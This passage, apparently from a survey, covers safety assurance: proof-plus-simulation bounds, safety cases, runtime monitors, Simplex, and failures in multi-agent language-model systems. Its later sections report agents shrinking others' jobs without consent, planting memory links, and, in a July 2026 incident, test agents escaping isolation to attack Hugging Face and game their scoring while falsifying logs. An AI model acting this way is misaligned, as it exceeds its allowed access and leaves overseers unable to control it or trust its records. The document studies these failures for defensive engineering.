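| Cases covered by the proof | 35% | 53% |
| Bound without the merge | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Bound with the merge | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Without the merge, the drone completed 1,752 runs with no failure, and the formula for clean runs gives a lower bound of 99.61 per cent on its success rate. With the merge, it completed 1,738 simulated runs, again with no failure, and the proof covered another 1,980 scenes. The total of 3,718 successes raises the bound to 99.81 per cent. The largest failure rate that the evidence allows falls by about half, from 0.39 to 0.19 per cent.

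Simulation alone would have needed about 17 hours to reach the same bound, so the proof saved about nine hours of computing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work the proof takes to write. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time. For the drone, they used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, which wrote the proofs in a few minutes, although the two studies were similarly complex. ScenicProver writes the statement to be proved and Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot get an invalid proof accepted.

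The braking result calls for more caution. Its lower figure already combines a test of the perception component with an assumption about the brakes and a proof about the controller, although Vin and colleagues describe it as the result of testing the whole system. Combining the figures for perception and brakes by the rule gives 92.55 + 99 − 100 = 91.55 per cent. The merge raises the perception bound to 95.59 per cent, which gives 94.59 per cent for the car.

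Most of this rise comes from an odd difference in the perception component's measured failure rate. The component failed in 220 of 3,594 runs (6.1 per cent) without the merge and in 197 of 5,519 cases (3.6 per cent) with it. The two rates should be about equal, because the component and its requirement are the same and a proof cannot change how often the component errs. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, and Vin and colleagues do not comment on it. If the first rate had also been 3.6 per cent, the bound for the car without the merge would have been about 94.4 per cent, and the merge would have added only about 0.2 percentage points.

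In the conditions the proof covers, the simulated radar or laser may sometimes have a larger error than the proof assumes. Ordinary testing would count the resulting failures, but the merged analysis would miss them because it does not simulate those conditions. The published counts don't show whether this happened. In the drone study, neither analysis found a failure, so it does not have this problem and is the better evidence for the method.

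### Which assumptions matter most

ScenicProver assumes that its pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that an unlucky sample in one test does not make an unlucky sample in another more likely. It can therefore multiply the confidences, so two results at 99.9 per cent give 99.8 per cent. The assumption makes little difference here, because without it the engineers could apply the p₁ + p₂ − 1 rule to the confidences, which also gives 99.8 per cent to one decimal place.

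A mistake that affects several tests in the same way is more serious. For example, if the simulator gives every road too much grip, all the test results may be too favourable, and the confidence figure does not reflect this reality gap.

The braking study also treats the sensor promises as certain within their stated conditions. If the promises for the radar and laser each held in only 99 per cent of those cases, the rule would give 98 per cent instead of 100 for the part with a proof, which would lower the merged bound for perception by 0.7 percentage points. ScenicProver can include such doubts, but only if the engineers state them.

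Vin and colleagues acknowledge that both studies are simplified. The sensors are small programs that take the true distance or position from the simulator and add errors. The car's "camera" adds a little random noise and contains no neural network, so it cannot repeatedly miss a white van against a bright sky. The studies show how to combine evidence about a component whose inner workings are unknown, but they do not test the method on a real camera's neural network. Vin and colleagues plan a more detailed study of a real system.

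### What an assurance case adds

Before a car goes on the road, someone has to decide whether a figure like 94.59 per cent is good enough and whether the assumptions behind it are believable. An assurance case, which many industries call a safety case, is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, the idea developed in response to disasters such as the 1957 Windscale reactor fire and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

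The main novelty of an assurance case is its explicit argument. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) contrasts this approach with standards that essentially list the evidence a manufacturer must produce. DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs but does not explain why meeting them is enough. Such lists are based on experience with earlier systems and may not cover the hazards of a new one.

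ScenicProver produces a simple assurance case automatically. For the braking car, its main claims are:

| Claim | Evidence | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays more than 5 m from the vehicle ahead | The four claims below, joined by a Lean proof | 94.59% |
| The reported distance is within 0.1 m of the true one | Sensor promises and a proof for 35% of cases, simulation for the rest | 95.59% |
| The speedometer is accurate | Assumption | 100% |
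| The controller brakes fully below the threshold | Lean proof | 100% |
| Full braking slows the car by a set amount | Assumption | 99% |

The table shows reviewers where the uncertainty comes from. More camera tests could not raise the bound for the car above 99 per cent, because the engineers assume that the brakes work in only 99 per cent of cases. Reviewers can also look for what the case leaves out. The top claim concerns only the vehicle ahead, so the case gives no reason to believe that the car is safe for a driver behind it.

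A full assurance case must also argue that the engineers have identified all the hazards. It includes reasons for trusting the evidence, such as reliable test tools or competent staff. Hawkins recommends presenting these reasons separately, because otherwise readers can lose track of how the design reduces each risk. Rushby points out that most steps in such an argument make a claim credible without proving it, and that there is no generally agreed way to measure how strong the whole argument is.

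### Arguing towards a wanted conclusion

People who set out to show that a car is safe may look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias. Leveson, the safety engineer who treats safety as a property of the whole system, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases on these grounds, notably in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Hawkins lists the related criticisms that engineers may write the safety case only after finishing the design and may treat it as paperwork.

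All three problems can occur together. Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. But he also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper care would have prevented the loss. The accident is stronger evidence against bad safety cases than against using safety cases at all.

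Leveson prefers a required process. In *NYTimes*, a 2014 post to a system safety mailing list, she argues that such a process is not subject to confirmation bias, because a company that has to follow fixed steps does not choose which information to give the regulator. This prevents selection by the company, but whoever writes the steps can still leave something out. The American braking standard, for example, specifies its tests in detail, but none of them measures the risk to the vehicle behind. Wilkinson makes a similar point in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, arguing that fixed rules also rest on the belief that anyone who follows them will be safe.

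Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and answers that a strong regulator must challenge the safety case. He had helped develop the safety case regime for British offshore oil and design the Australian regulator, so he is not a neutral observer. He also disputes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. His objection is that she gives no source.

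Hawkins wants the challenge to begin earlier, while engineers are still writing the argument. After each step, they have to look for reasons why the new claim might be false or its support inadequate. If the claim is that the car reports accurate distances, a test in which it reports 60 metres when the true gap is 20 is evidence that the claim is false. If all the test images come from dry days, the claim may still be true, but the evidence doesn't establish it for rain. An independent reviewer then examines the result.

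Safety engineers call such objections defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes searching for them systematically and also writing an opposing case that the system is unsafe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its writers have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. An engineer who asked what might make the braking car unsafe would be more likely to think of the driver behind than one who asked what shows that it is safe.

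The search for objections can also be biased. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a structured method, the search can become superficial and depend on who does the reviewing. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that there are few rigorous studies of how well safety cases work in practice, and major accidents are too rare to separate the effect of a safety case from other influences. A 2003 literature review that he cites found good support for the view that the British rules improved the identification and control of hazards, which is a more modest result than fewer accidents.

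Exact figures do not remove the bias either. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate measures of confidence to create "an illusion of rigor". In ScenicProver, for example, the engineers choose how often it rains in the simulated scenes. If they described a sunnier region, so that the proof covered 80 per cent of the cases instead of 35, the formula for the weak merge would raise the bound for perception from about 95.7 to 98.7 per cent without any improvement to the car. The higher figure is justified if the car will really drive in that region. A reviewer has to check this by comparing the simulated weather with local records, because Lean and ScenicProver would accept either description.

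## What happens when an assumption fails after deployment?

A contract applies only when its assumption holds. The proof for the braking car assumes a dry road, so on a wet road the engineers no longer know whether the car will stop in time. When they combine many contracts, one false assumption can remove the guarantee for the whole system, even if every component works as designed.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express this as a rule for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment:

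(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the property)

Engineers can prove the first part before deployment. The second part depends on the road, the weather and the state of the car, so it can become false within hours.

### Which assumptions do engineers make?

Li and colleagues read 104 research papers from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. They then labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with more than one label. The examples here come from the braking car:

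| Kind of assumption | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations for the brakes match the real brakes |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The vehicle ahead is stationary |
| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes can slow the car by 8 m/s² |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The reported distance is within 2 m of the true gap |

The last share is surprisingly small, given that the braking proof fails without the 2-metre figure. Li and colleagues conclude that many papers rely on accurate sensing without stating it. They also found few assumptions about neural networks, although these systems often use such networks. The study does not count unstated assumptions, so it cannot show how often authors leave them out. Some sensor assumptions may also be counted under the broad modelling label, and authors may have omitted others to save space.

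The study distinguishes materials that engineers fix before deployment, such as training images, from conditions that the system meets in operation, such as lighting and network delays. It does not count how many assumptions a running system could check. For the braking car, the answers vary:

| Assumption | Can the car check it while driving? |
|---|---|
| The speed is at most 20 m/s | Yes, with the speedometer |
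| A distance arrives every 0.1 s | Yes, with a clock |
| There is no rain or snow | Mostly, with a rain sensor |
| The reported distance is within 2 m of the true gap | Only indirectly, by comparing sensors |
| The vehicle ahead comes into view at 40 m or more | Yes, but too late |

In the last case, suppose the car rounds a bend and a parked van appears 25 metres ahead. The car can detect that the assumption has failed, but it needs 29 metres to stop. A check helps only if it leaves enough time to act, so the car would have to slow down before the bend.

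### Partitioning: making some assumptions true by design

Engineers can prevent some failures by removing the pathway that would cause them. The brake controller in the earlier example ran late because it shared a processor with the navigation display. Partitioning prevents this with a small program called a separation kernel. If the display gets stuck in an endless loop, the kernel interrupts it and the brake controller runs on schedule.

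A faulty component on a shared network might transmit constantly and block messages from other components. Engineers cannot rely on the faulty component to stop itself, so they put another device between it and the network to limit when or how often it can transmit. This device can also fail, for example when radiation disturbs its circuits. Rushby considers such networks very demanding to design, although manufacturers already sell them.

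Partitioning also reduces the work of verification. Rushby writes that partitioning guarantees "preservation of prior properties" when engineers add a component, so they don't have to recheck that the brakes respond on time after adding a music player. But they have to specify which programs may communicate, and for a modern aircraft this configuration takes up many megabytes. A mistake in it could open an unintended pathway between programs. Partitioning also doesn't help when an assumption about the outside world is false, such as the assumption that the road is dry.

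### Runtime monitors and what they miss

A runtime monitor is a program that checks during operation whether an assumption or a safety rule still holds. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, describe it as adding a second promise to the contract:

(A ⇒ G) and (not A ⇒ alarm)

The second promise is hard to keep because the monitor may not observe everything that matters. Sokolsky and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates a journey's length from satellite positions. Each line of its input contains a time, a latitude and a longitude. The monitor checks that the values are within the permitted ranges and that the times never go backwards.

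Suppose a new sensor adds the altitude to each line. A version of the program that reads one number after another will mistake the altitude for the next line's time, and that time for a latitude. One of these values will probably break a rule and trigger the monitor's alarm. A version that reads a line at a time and uses only the first three numbers will still give the right answer.

Suppose the sensor stops sending line breaks. The first version doesn't need them, but the second treats the whole journey as one line, reads only the first position and calculates the wrong distance. That position is valid, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the input ended with the number of positions, the monitor could detect that some were missing, but someone would have to think of adding it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise describes monitors as making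 only "selected" verification obligations observable in operation.

The system must also be able to respond to an alarm. Rushby notes that monitors often turn a malfunction into a loss of function, which is an improvement in an aircraft with a backup for the lost part. But a car on a motorway can't simply switch off its controller.

### Simplex: handing over to a simpler controller

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce designs in which a trusted program overrides a pilot or controller that engineers cannot fully verify.

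Simplex, the best-known design of this kind, has an advanced controller that normally runs the system, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers safely on critical systems. Researchers later applied it to neural networks.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while it can still prevent the accident. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The safe region therefore contains only states from which the safe controller can keep the car out of danger. But a small certified region leaves the advanced controller little freedom, as Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction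 of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*.

*SOTER* (2018) presents a programming framework for drones with a simple switching rule. Every Δ seconds, the monitor calculates whether any possible commands could take the drone out of the safe region within 2Δ. If so, it switches immediately.

Applied to the braking car, the rule shows why frequent checks matter. At 20 metres per second, the safe controller needs a gap of at least 30 metres. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 4 metres in 2Δ, so the monitor has to switch when the gap falls below 34 metres. With a check every half second, it would have to switch at 50 metres, and the safe controller would take over far more often. (These figures leave out the error in the measured distance.)

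In one drone test, the drone took 10 seconds to fly a short course with the advanced controller alone, but it could crash. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 with Simplex.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with contracts in systems with several components, so that the contracts hold even when the advanced controllers are unverified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the backup controller is safe, so even the backup can be a neural network.

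### How much protection do the layers give?

Suppose an assumption fails in 1 per cent of runs. The monitor notices 90 per cent of these failures, and the fallback then succeeds in 95 per cent of the cases it takes over:

| What happens | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| The assumption holds | 99% |
| It fails, the monitor notices, and the fallback succeeds | 0.855% |
| It fails, the monitor notices, and the fallback fails | 0.045% |
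| It fails, and the monitor misses it | 0.1% |

Nothing protects the system in the last two rows, which add up to 0.145 per cent of runs, or about one in 690. Some of these runs may still end without harm. Perfecting the monitor would help more than perfecting the fallback, because it would leave 0.05 per cent of runs unprotected rather than 0.1 per cent.

False alarms matter too. If the monitor also raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the runs in which the assumption holds, 0.99 per cent of all runs will have a false alarm and 0.9 per cent a justified one, so more than half of all alarms will be false. If the fallback is full braking, each false alarm puts the driver behind at risk.

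### When one event defeats both layers

The figure of 0.145 per cent is correct only if the engineers measured the fallback's success in runs where the assumption had failed. Suppose the assumption is that the road is dry, the fallback is full braking, and the engineers measured its 95 per cent success rate on a dry track. Ice makes the assumption false and the fallback nearly useless. If the brakes can slow the car by only 1 metre per second squared, the car needs 200 metres instead of 25 to stop from 20 metres per second, even if braking starts immediately.

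If ice causes every failure of the assumption, 1 per cent of runs are unprotected, about seven times the calculated 0.145 per cent. Even if ice causes only one failure in five, the unprotected share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.145 = 0.316 per cent, more than twice the calculated figure.

The drone experiments in *SOTER* show how this can happen in software. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controllers took over and prevented a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller in time. If the crashes are separate from the 109 successes, the fallback failed in 34 of 143 cases, or 24 per cent. The paper's proof that safe modules remain safe when combined depends on each module running on schedule. The researchers believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent these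 crashes, but they did not test this.

A second copy of the same fallback would not solve such problems. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience with digital control systems in the nuclear industry, where the main concern is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, but two different braking programs can still both fail on ice because they depend on the same tyres.

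In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) examine what a safety layer may share with the component it monitors. In their simulated car, a neural network drives, and a simpler laser-based detector brakes if the network misses an obstacle. They prove that the detector must not use the output of any machine-learning component that the network's obstacle detection depends on. If it does, the risk when both are faulty rises from zero to f₁ × f₃, where f₁ is the probability that a missed obstacle leads to an unsafe command and f₃ is the probability that the shared fault reaches the safety layer.

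The safety layer can use the network's estimate of the lanes, because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. In ten runs in which the network ignored an obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed every time without the safety layer and never with it. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the safety layer stopped the car needlessly in nine of ten runs without the lane estimates and in three with them.

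Glare could still disrupt both lane and obstacle detection. The safety layer might then place a real obstacle in the wrong lane and brake too little. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such double failures. They also assume that the sensors and brakes work and that the obstacles don't move, so each of these conditions needs its own defence.

### What to check again after a change

Engineers sometimes change an assumption or guarantee by replacing a component. As long as the new component meets the old contract, the other proofs remain valid. If its guarantee is weaker, they have to check every component that relies on that guarantee. If its assumption is stricter, they have to check whether the component's surroundings still satisfy that assumption.

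These checks can spread to other parts of the system. Suppose a retrained camera network has an error of up to 4 metres instead of 2. The engineers raise the braking threshold from 35 to 37 metres, which restores the 1-metre margin (37 − 4 − 2 − 30 = 1). But the car may now brake at a true gap of up to 41 metres, up from 37. If a lane-change function starts to steer around parked vehicles at 38 metres and assumes that emergency braking has not begun by then, it no longer works as intended. The engineers have to check that function again, even though nobody changed it.

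*Magnifier* (Bagheri, Sirjani and colleagues, 2022) automates this kind of search for air traffic. It divides the airspace into areas, each with planned times and places at which aircraft enter and leave. When a storm closes part of one area, the method finds new routes there and checks whether aircraft still cross that area's borders as planned. If they do, the check ends. If not, the method also finds new routes in the affected neighbouring areas, joins those areas to the first and checks the borders of the combined area.

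In the example, the storm delays one aircraft, which enters the second area at step 5 instead of step 3. It would now meet another aircraft there, so the controller reroutes that second aircraft, which then enters the first area at step 7 instead of step 9 and affects that area again. Checking the areas separately could mean rechecking each one repeatedly as the other changes, but joining them puts all of these effects inside one area.

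Bagheri and colleagues tested this on a simulated airspace with nine areas and 2,000 aircraft. Apart from outliers, *Magnifier* finished each check in under 22 seconds, compared with about 2,190 seconds for a method that did not divide the airspace. These times cover 120 of 150 tests. Of the remaining 30, the rerouting got stuck in 27 and three exceeded the time limit. In the worst case, the effect spreads everywhere and *Magnifier* has to check the whole system. The researchers argue that it would still do less work than the other method, but leave a formal proof to future research.

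The method also requires engineers to know each area's neighbours. In the San Francisco outage, a similar search starting from one robotaxi would have reached the first-responder hotline only if someone had recorded that a surge in requests could delay it.

### Why retraining can reopen so many contracts

The effects of retraining a neural network are harder to contain than those of rerouting an aircraft. *Magnifier* can compare planned and actual border crossings exactly, but engineers have to estimate a network's errors from new test data. Retraining may also change the network's outputs in situations the engineers did not mean to affect. If one network reports both lanes and obstacles, training it to recognise pedestrians better may change its lane estimates and so affect every contract that depends on them.

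Hobbs and colleagues note that Simplex lets engineers change the advanced controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof holds for any commands that controller gives. This applies only if the monitor and fallback do not depend on the part that changed. The proof also does not limit how often the fallback takes over, so a retrained controller could cause many more emergency stops even though the proof still holds.

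Retraining can also make a monitor miss errors it used to catch. In the earlier example of the camera that learned the radar's mistakes, a monitor might raise an alarm if the camera's and radar's distances differ by more than 10 metres. When the radar wrongly reports 60 metres, the old camera's reading of 25 triggers an alarm, but the retrained camera's reading of 58 does not. The engineers therefore have to retest the monitor with the new network, even though the monitor's code hasn't changed.

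## What changes when the components are AI agents?

Developers increasingly build systems from several AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. One agent might plan the work, another carry it out and a third check it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) investigated why such teams often do little better than a single agent. They studied seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and six experts labelled what went wrong. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result.

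Suppose three agents share the job of moving a design review to 14:00. The planning agent doesn't tell the booking agent that other teams' bookings are off limits, which is a fault in the specification. The booking agent cancels one and reports it, but the planning agent ignores the message, which is a fault in coordination. The checking agent then confirms only the new time. The task succeeds, and the cancelled booking is a hidden side effect.

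The list gives reviewers failures to look for but doesn't predict much. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an engineer can't tell from a system's design which of the 14 failures it is most likely to have. A later list in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes only from runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often the same faults occur when the task succeeds.

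### Which conditions of the earlier methods weaken?

In the braking car, the perception component sends the controller a number in metres, but agents usually send each other sentences. "Room 5 should be free" may report a check or a guess, and a contract must distinguish between them. Sometimes the receiving program can't read the message. *MASLab* (2025) reports a test with a small language model in which formatting errors accounted for 57 per cent of the failures on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers chose that case because it stood out, and larger models make fewer such errors. Formatting errors are also the easier problem, because software can detect a missing field but not a guess that reads like a fact.

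An agent's behaviour also depends on its context, all the text in front of it when it acts. A context of 100,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^500,000 values, more than the camera image in the earlier section. What an agent has read can also affect its behaviour long afterwards. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which an outsider planted in an agent's memory a link to a document of rules that the outsider could edit. The agent later shared the link with a second agent without being asked. A test of the second agent the day before would not have included that link.

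*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses a pair of agents to prove that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together. In outline, one agent writes messages but never runs a program. The other stops without doing anything when it is alone, but runs a dangerous program if it receives a matching message. Each agent alone is safe on every input, but the pair is unsafe exactly when the message matches. For agents with limited memory, checking the whole system can in principle determine whether it is safe, but this may take up to N^n steps for n agents, where N depends on the limits of a single agent. With N = 1,000, checking three agents may take up to a billion steps.

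Agents that share tools can also interfere with each other. In the braking car, only the perception component writes the reported distance, but any agent with access to the company calendar can change its entries. One agent may find Room 5 free, and another may book it before the first agent acts. A contract for the first agent would have to cover everything the other agents can do to the calendar between its check and its action.

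Finally, an agent's developer often rents the language model from another company, which can replace it. The developer may not learn of the change, and may have no error limit to check the new model against. The car's manufacturer, by contrast, knows when it retrains the camera network and can compare the new error with the old 2-metre limit.

### Cascading effects

Several companies often supply the parts of one AI system. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use the word "cascade" for the way these parts act on each other's outputs, so that their effects add up, weaken or cancel. Their example is a chatbot that a company offers its staff for mental health support:

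1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
3. An outside service reads all this and classifies it as a mental health crisis.
4. A language model receives the crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply.
5. The company ends up with a formal report about a moment of ordinary stress.

Each part may have done what its maker intended. Suppose the maker of the crisis detector tested it on single messages. The error rate from those tests is weak evidence of how the detector handles a message that arrives with weeks of history attached. The maker doesn't know that the company adds the history, and the company may not know how the maker tested the detector, so neither may notice that the contract's assumption is false.

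Neumann and Singh find that auditors mostly examine either the language model or the finished application. An audit of the model leaves out the database and the detector. An audit of the application might reveal too many crisis reports, but not which combination of parts produces them. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to trace how each part changes the data passing through the system. They expect tracing to become harder with agents, which can choose their tools during a run and assemble a new chain each time.

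The paper makes an argument and reports no experiments. Its review of existing audits is good evidence that auditors rarely examine these interactions, but the chatbot is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't measure how often cascades cause harm.

### The same model alone and in a team

To show that interaction causes a failure, researchers need to compare the team with its agents working alone, because a language model that makes a mistake in a team might have made it alone. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on the security of such teams, does not accept a repeated single-agent weakness as evidence of an interaction. Teams can also reduce errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that several agents can outvote one that makes a mistake.

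*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team built from the same model on 12 tasks. In ten tasks, the agents wrote a business proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which US authorities had punished a company, such as a bank that had raised its profits through discriminatory lending. In the other two, the agents wrote software. One program had to recommend news articles that attract many views, and the other had to decide cheaply which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Each task had one score for the business goal and another for harm, such as the share of false news or missed sepsis cases.

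With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on harm. Single agents refused some proposals, but these refusals explain only about a fifth of the difference. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their source gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and teams 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The transcripts suggest two causes. First, a manager agent split the work into narrow tasks, and concerns it hadn't written into a task tended to get lost. Second, agents that raised ethical objections had little influence, because other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers did not correct these problems. In one run, an agent approved a plan that maximised false news even though the agent's own design had been more balanced.

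The researchers then replaced Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5. These are the changes in the ethics score that follow from their regression:

| Task | Change for a single agent | Change for a team |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | +0.07 | +0.50 |
| News recommendations | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.02 | +0.17 |

For the proposals and the sepsis task, replacing the model nearly removed the difference between teams and single agents, but a test of the single agent would have shown almost no effect. For the news task, teams and single agents improved equally, so the difference remained. The new model helped in these cases, but the results show that a developer can't infer from a single-agent test how a replacement will change a team.

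The difference doesn't appear with every model. Shen and colleagues found a large difference for Claude Sonnet 4 but none overall for GPT-4.1, whose single agents already scored low on ethics. GPT-5-mini teams often failed at basics such as sending emails in the right format. Most of these models are more than a year old, so the difference may be larger or smaller in current ones.

### One agent each, or one for everybody?

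The agents in those teams shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and compete for something limited. They compared a team with one agent per person against a single agent that serves everyone. Here are the results for two newer Claude models when the team's agents could message each other:

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
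|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the highest possible value. The third shows the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams never did anything. For Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, the agents often had the facts they needed but booked a later day or suggested something other than an appointment. Direct messages didn't help, and Opus 5 did better without them. Clearer instructions raised its success rate to 95.3 per cent, above that of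 the single agent, so using several agents doesn't inevitably lead to poor results. But the remedies also differed between settings, so an engineer has to identify the failure before choosing a remedy.

The computing budget also led GPT and Qwen agents to stop or shrink other agents' jobs without their agreement, on average between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this side effect usually had higher group scores than runs of the same scenario without it, so a developer who selected teams by their total output would tend to select for it. A Claude model judged whether the other agent had agreed, and Paliskara and colleagues did not compare its judgements with human ones.

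### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by running tens of thousands of agents, each on its own task and supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and outside investigators both published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The details here come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

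Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to make the scoring program pass them anyway. They began exchanging messages on 8 July and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Agents began the attack on 11 July, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Of 533 agents that had already been communicating for some hours, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. In their recorded reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but considered it useful to the group. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get round.

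The agents divided the work, and one sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. METR concludes that a lone agent could not have run some of these experiments. It is less sure how much the cooperation helped overall, because the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program during the days METR studied.

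Scoring each agent separately would give a poor picture of such a group, because an agent that gave up its own task to help the others would look like an ordinary failure. The incident also undermines the statistics of testing, because the formula for clean runs in the first section requires independent runs, and a thousand agents that exchange messages do not provide a thousand independent results.

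The records were not fully reliable either. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined. All the cases it found were small tests, but it can't rule out others it missed. An engineer who searches a log for side effects therefore has to know whether the agents could alter it. METR also had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though it says such agents are often unreliable.

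*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing the assembled system in a controlled environment over many rounds, because group failures take time to develop. The attack supports this, since it came more than two days after the first messages. But the agents were already in a controlled environment, and it failed to contain them. Group tests therefore need isolation strong enough to contain anything the agents can do together. Tests of single agents do not measure those combined abilities.

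### Rules that software can enforce

A program can't easily check what an agent means, but it can check what the agent does. Agents act through tools, and the software that runs a tool can refuse a request. For the agent that moves the design review, an engineer could write three kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Typed permission | The agent may change only its own user's bookings |
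| Information flow | Nothing from a customer's file may go into a message to an outsider |
| Temporal rule | The agent may cancel a booking only after its owner has agreed |

Each rule is a small contract whose guarantee doesn't depend on the language model. SABENCH's lists of permitted writes are like the first kind, but SABENCH only records violations, while these rules would prevent them.

Paliskara and colleagues measured the effect of a permission and a temporal rule. In their experiment, agents for 4 to 16 people arrange something together, such as a food order, and one person has a special request. Suppose Ana wants only a side dish. Her agent sends this request to the agent that is about to place the order, but the message waits for delivery, so the other agent can order before it arrives. The special request went to the right agent in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but it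 was in that agent's context at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. When the request was in context, the order respected it in 56 to 68 per cent of runs, compared with 19 to 36 per cent when it was not.

The temporal rule closes this gap:

always (the agent places the order implies it has no unread messages)

The server that handles the order enforces the rule. If an agent tries to order with messages waiting, the server refuses until the agent has read them. The researchers reran team runs that had previously failed and counted how many now respected the request:

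| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, with notes on the order and acknowledgements by its owners | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Many failed runs succeed the second time by luck, so the first row is the right comparison. The temporal rule added about 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. The permission made no noticeable difference, because a lead agent can also order too early. In a separate test, the researchers only told the agents not to order early or override each other, which also helped, but the teams stayed well below the single agent and overrides continued.

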